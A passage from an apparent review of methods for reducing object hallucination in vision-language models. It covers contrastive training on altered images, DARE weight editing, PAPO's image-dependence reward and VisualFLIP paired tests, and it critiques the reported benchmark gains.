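If the similarities are 0.30 and 0.25, the fraction is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If training moves them apart to 0.35 and 0.20, the fraction is 95% and the loss is 0.05. A second loss trains the model to write the correct answer for the original image, which keeps it able to answer questions.

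The two images show the same scene and look nearly alike to a person. If the first contains a truck, so does the second. The training therefore pushes the altered copy away from a text that still describes it correctly. Ordinary adversarial training instead teaches the model to answer correctly despite the alteration. Xu and colleagues argue that their pairs isolate the features that trigger hallucination, but a pair of images with and without the truck would more naturally teach the model what the image shows.

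Training with altered images as negatives worked better than the alternatives tested on LLaVA-1.5 with the same data and training budget. It raised average POPE accuracy from 84.2% to 88.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 85.1%, adversarial training 84.8% and standard DPO 84.9%. Using hallucinated captions as negatives instead of altered images also gave 84.9%. The extra training data alone therefore explains little of the gain.

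A further comparison model, trained with unrelated photographs as negatives, is less useful because something probably went wrong in its training. It reported absent objects as present in 34% of the random questions but only 12% of the popular ones, although random objects are normally easier to rule out.

The adversarial version of POPE shows that the method did different things to different models. Misses, false alarms and $d'$ come from Xu and colleagues' precision and recall:

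| Model | Accuracy | Misses | False alarms | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.9% → 84.1% | 8.9% → 9.5% | 35.3% → 22.3% | 1.73 → 2.07 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 70.0% → 77.1% | 20.9% → 29.2% | 39.0% → 16.5% | 1.09 → 1.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% → 87.7% | 22.2% → 14.8% | 5.0% → 9.8% | 2.41 → 2.34 |

After further training, LLaVA was better at telling present objects from absent ones, but Qwen2.5-VL was not. Qwen2.5-VL's recall rose from 77.8% to 85.2%, while its precision fell from 94.0% to 89.7%. Its accuracy improved only because it missed fewer objects. It also reported absent objects about twice as often as before, which makes the trained model worse for anyone concerned about invented objects. Its $d'$ also did not change on the other two versions of POPE.

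Some of the recovered misses may not have been errors, because Neuhaus and Hein found wrong "yes" answers among POPE's labels. Those labels and the training images both come from COCO, so a model could gain points by learning what COCO's annotators call a motorcycle. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images should have taught LLaVA the same labeling habits, but LLaVA gained less than a point from it. Xu and colleagues report no such control for Qwen2.5-VL.

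They also rank their method above two released models trained on preferences, CHiP-DPO and OPA-DPO, for its slightly higher adversarial accuracy (84.1%, against 83.9% and 82.7%). Both of those models lean towards "no", missing 26% and 30% of present objects and reporting only 6% and 4% of absent ones. Their $d'$ values are 2.18 and 2.25, higher than the method's 2.07, so they would probably be more accurate than it with a better cut-off for "yes". In these two cases, preference training seems to have made LLaVA better at telling present objects from absent ones, as well as more inclined to answer "no".

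Outside yes/no questions, the gains are small. The share of LLaVA's captions that mention an absent object fell from 50.8% to 49.4%. On AMBER, which has its own set of images, accuracy on the question part rose from 71.6% to 72.9%. Counting improved more, from 67.3% to 70.5% on 1,000 questions, although the training included no counting.

It is unclear how much the encoder contributed to the gain, because Xu and colleagues updated the encoder, connector and language model together. The language model's learning rate was twenty times the encoder's. Putting the original encoder back into the trained model would give a rough idea of how much of the gain depends on the changes to the encoder.

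### Editing the weights without training

Lee, Lee and Park (2026), in *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination*, change the weights by direct calculation. Their starting point is an earlier method called Nullu, which works in three steps:

1. The model processes pairs of captions, one truthful and one with a hallucinated object. At each layer, subtracting the truthful caption's internal vector from the hallucinated one's gives a difference.
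2. A standard decomposition finds the few directions $V$ along which these differences are largest.
3. The edit removes those directions from everything the layer's weight matrix $W$ can produce:

$$W_{\text{edit}} = (I - V V^\top)\, W,$$

where $I$ is here the identity matrix. For example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the layer would have produced (3, 2), the component along that direction is 3.4 and the edited layer produces (0.96, −0.72).

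Lee and colleagues found that this edit reduces attention to the visual tokens by an average of 7.53% across the upper half of LLaVA-1.5's layers. They suspect that directions taken from text alone overlap with those that carry visual information. The edit also rarely changes which of the two words scores higher, the true one or the hallucinated one, because the gap between their logits hardly changes.

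DARE keeps the text directions and adds two more kinds. The first comes from the model's own captions and captures how its internal vectors change over the last few steps before it names an absent object. The second comes from pairs of COCO photographs in which an editor removed one object from the second picture. The model processes both pictures with the same caption, so any difference must come from the image. With all three kinds, attention to the visual tokens still falls, but by only 2.32%. DARE therefore limits the damage of the text-based edit without making the model attend to the image more than it originally did.

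A direction that separates the two images in a pair, such as a photograph with a fork and the same photograph without one, could be the model's evidence that there is a fork. Removing the direction might weaken that evidence along with the hallucination, a possibility that Lee and colleagues don't address.

With all three kinds of training combined, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that name an absent object fell from 24.3% to 14.9%. Text directions alone lowered it to 20.5%, and image pairs alone to 17.8%. Adding image pairs to the other two kinds of training lowered it only from 15.8% to 14.9%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Lee and colleagues don't report how many real objects the captions mention, so some of the improvement may come from captions that mention fewer objects overall. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the share fell from 36.4% to 33.2%, a much smaller relative drop than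 LLaVA-1.5's.

Their POPE gain is measured against a weak baseline. They report 79.5% for unedited LLaVA-1.5 on the random version with greedy decoding, whereas Yin and colleagues measured 87.1%. Compared with that higher figure, DARE's 89.7% is a gain of under 3 points instead of 10. Both hallucination tests and the image pairs used to make the edit draw on COCO photographs.

### Rewarding dependence on the image

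In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In a common version, GRPO, a correct final answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Each answer's score is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, those two score +1.73 and the others −0.58. Since the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct guess from the text scores the same as a correct answer based on the image.

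Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, add a term for dependence on the image. (They are not the group that compared vision encoders.) Their method, PAPO, hides a large share of the image's patches, 60% for example, and compares the probability of the same answer $o$ with and without them:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid Q, I)}{\pi_\theta(o \mid Q, I_{\text{mask}})}, \qquad D = \rho - \log \rho - 1 .$$

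Training increases both $D$ and the reward for correct answers. If hiding the patches makes no difference, $\rho = 1$ and $D = 0$. If the full image makes the answer twice as likely, $D$ is 0.31, and if it makes the answer ten times as likely, $D$ is 6.7. Since $D$ has no upper limit, a model can keep raising it without answering better, and training can collapse. Wang and colleagues add a penalty on uncertain predictions to prevent this.

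PAPO rewards a change in the prediction whether or not the answer is right. This reward is positive even when the full image makes the answer less likely ($D = 0.19$ for $\rho = 0.5$). PAPO therefore relies on its separate reward for correctness to make dependence on the image useful. Mistral's answers about chest X-rays show that a model can depend on the image without using it to answer correctly, since they changed with the image but not in step with the correct answer.

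Wang and colleagues report relative gains of 4.4% to 17.5% on eight benchmarks of mathematics, logic, counting and general knowledge. The 17.5% gain is over a model whose training had collapsed. In the other four comparisons, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 2.9 points. The average for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO rose from 58.8% to 61.7%. Most of that gain came from the counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The other seven benchmarks improved by about 1 point on average.

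The PAPO paper's manual review of errors suggests that perception did improve. In a sample of 200 errors by a model trained with GRPO, 67% came from misreading the image, such as attaching a label to the wrong side of a triangle. PAPO reduced such errors by 30.5%. This evidence comes from outside COCO's everyday objects, but it doesn't include questions about absent objects or false presuppositions, so it doesn't show whether PAPO reduces hallucination.

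Later proposals tie the reward more precisely to the use of the image. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) masks only the annotated evidence, finds the words in the response whose prediction shifts, and rewards correct answers in which the model's attention to the image is concentrated at those words. *MMRPT* (2025) takes a text, removes words that the model can recover only from the image, and rewards the model for supplying them.

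A direct test of whether a model relies on the image is to change the decisive detail and ask the same question again. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 687 such image pairs, most of them computer-drawn puzzles and none from COCO. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers correctly for both images. Among pairs with at least one right answer, the collapse rate is the share in which the model gives the same answer for both images. If every question had four options, random guessing would give a collapse rate of 29%.

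Five of their models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learned by reinforcement learning to use image tools such as zooming:

| Model | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2% | 53.0% |
| DeepEyes | 7.1% | 53.0% |
| PixelReasoner | 7.9% | 51.6% |
| CoF | 10.6% | 47.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 7.3% | 44.7% |
| DeepEyesV2 | 9.2% | 42.6% |

Some of the trained models changed their answers more often, but hardly any got more pairs right. This kind of training doesn't seem to make a small model's answers follow the decisive detail. Newer and larger models do far better. GPT-5.5 had a pair accuracy of 78.6% and a collapse rate of 5.8%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had 81.2% and 7.3%. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest collapse rate, 2.9%, but a pair accuracy of only 41.6%. It may have changed its answers without getting them right, or failed to finish some, leaving empty answers that don't count as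 collapses.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a reward based on masking the decisive region of the image. PAPO has no results on their pairs, which would test its aim better than accuracy on mathematics does.

### Does longer reasoning weaken the effect of the image?

Reinforcement learning often teaches models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and several studies suggest that these models rely less on the image. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) reports that reasoning models hallucinate more on general visual benchmarks than models without such training. It also reports that they give less attention to visual tokens, and that this attention falls further as the chain grows. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) compares reasoning models with the models they were trained from and finds the same shift of attention from image to text.

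Attention to the image falls partly because it is shared with more text tokens. If all tokens had equal scores, 576 visual tokens would get 85% of the attention alongside 100 text tokens, but 22% alongside 2,000. The reasoning may also have already put the relevant parts of the image into words, making further attention to the image less necessary. The rise in hallucination is more worrying than the attention figures, but longer answers may not be the only cause, because reasoning models are also trained differently from the others.

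Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, doubt that fading attention is the whole explanation, since it also occurs in models that don't reason at length. They find that models invent content mainly in steps where they make associations, which the paper calls divergent thinking. If so, the kind of reasoning matters as well as its length. That would fit Vo and colleagues' results on altered animals and logos, where accuracy rose and then fell as the reasoning chains grew longer.

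The survey *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025) describes one proposed remedy, which is to carry the image's information into later stages of the reasoning. This would help if the model has lost access to the image, but it would help less if the text the model has already generated commits it to an answer.

Zhu and colleagues' second experiment bears on that commitment. The model answered a question about the first image of a pair, then received the altered image in the same conversation, with its earlier answer still visible. Pair accuracy fell from 80.2% to 49.3% for Qwen3.6-Plus and from 45.3% to 27.7% for GPT-5-mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed (77.1% to 76.6%), and GPT-4o improved from 23.3% to 31.0%. The first image also remained in the conversation, so some models may have confused the two images.
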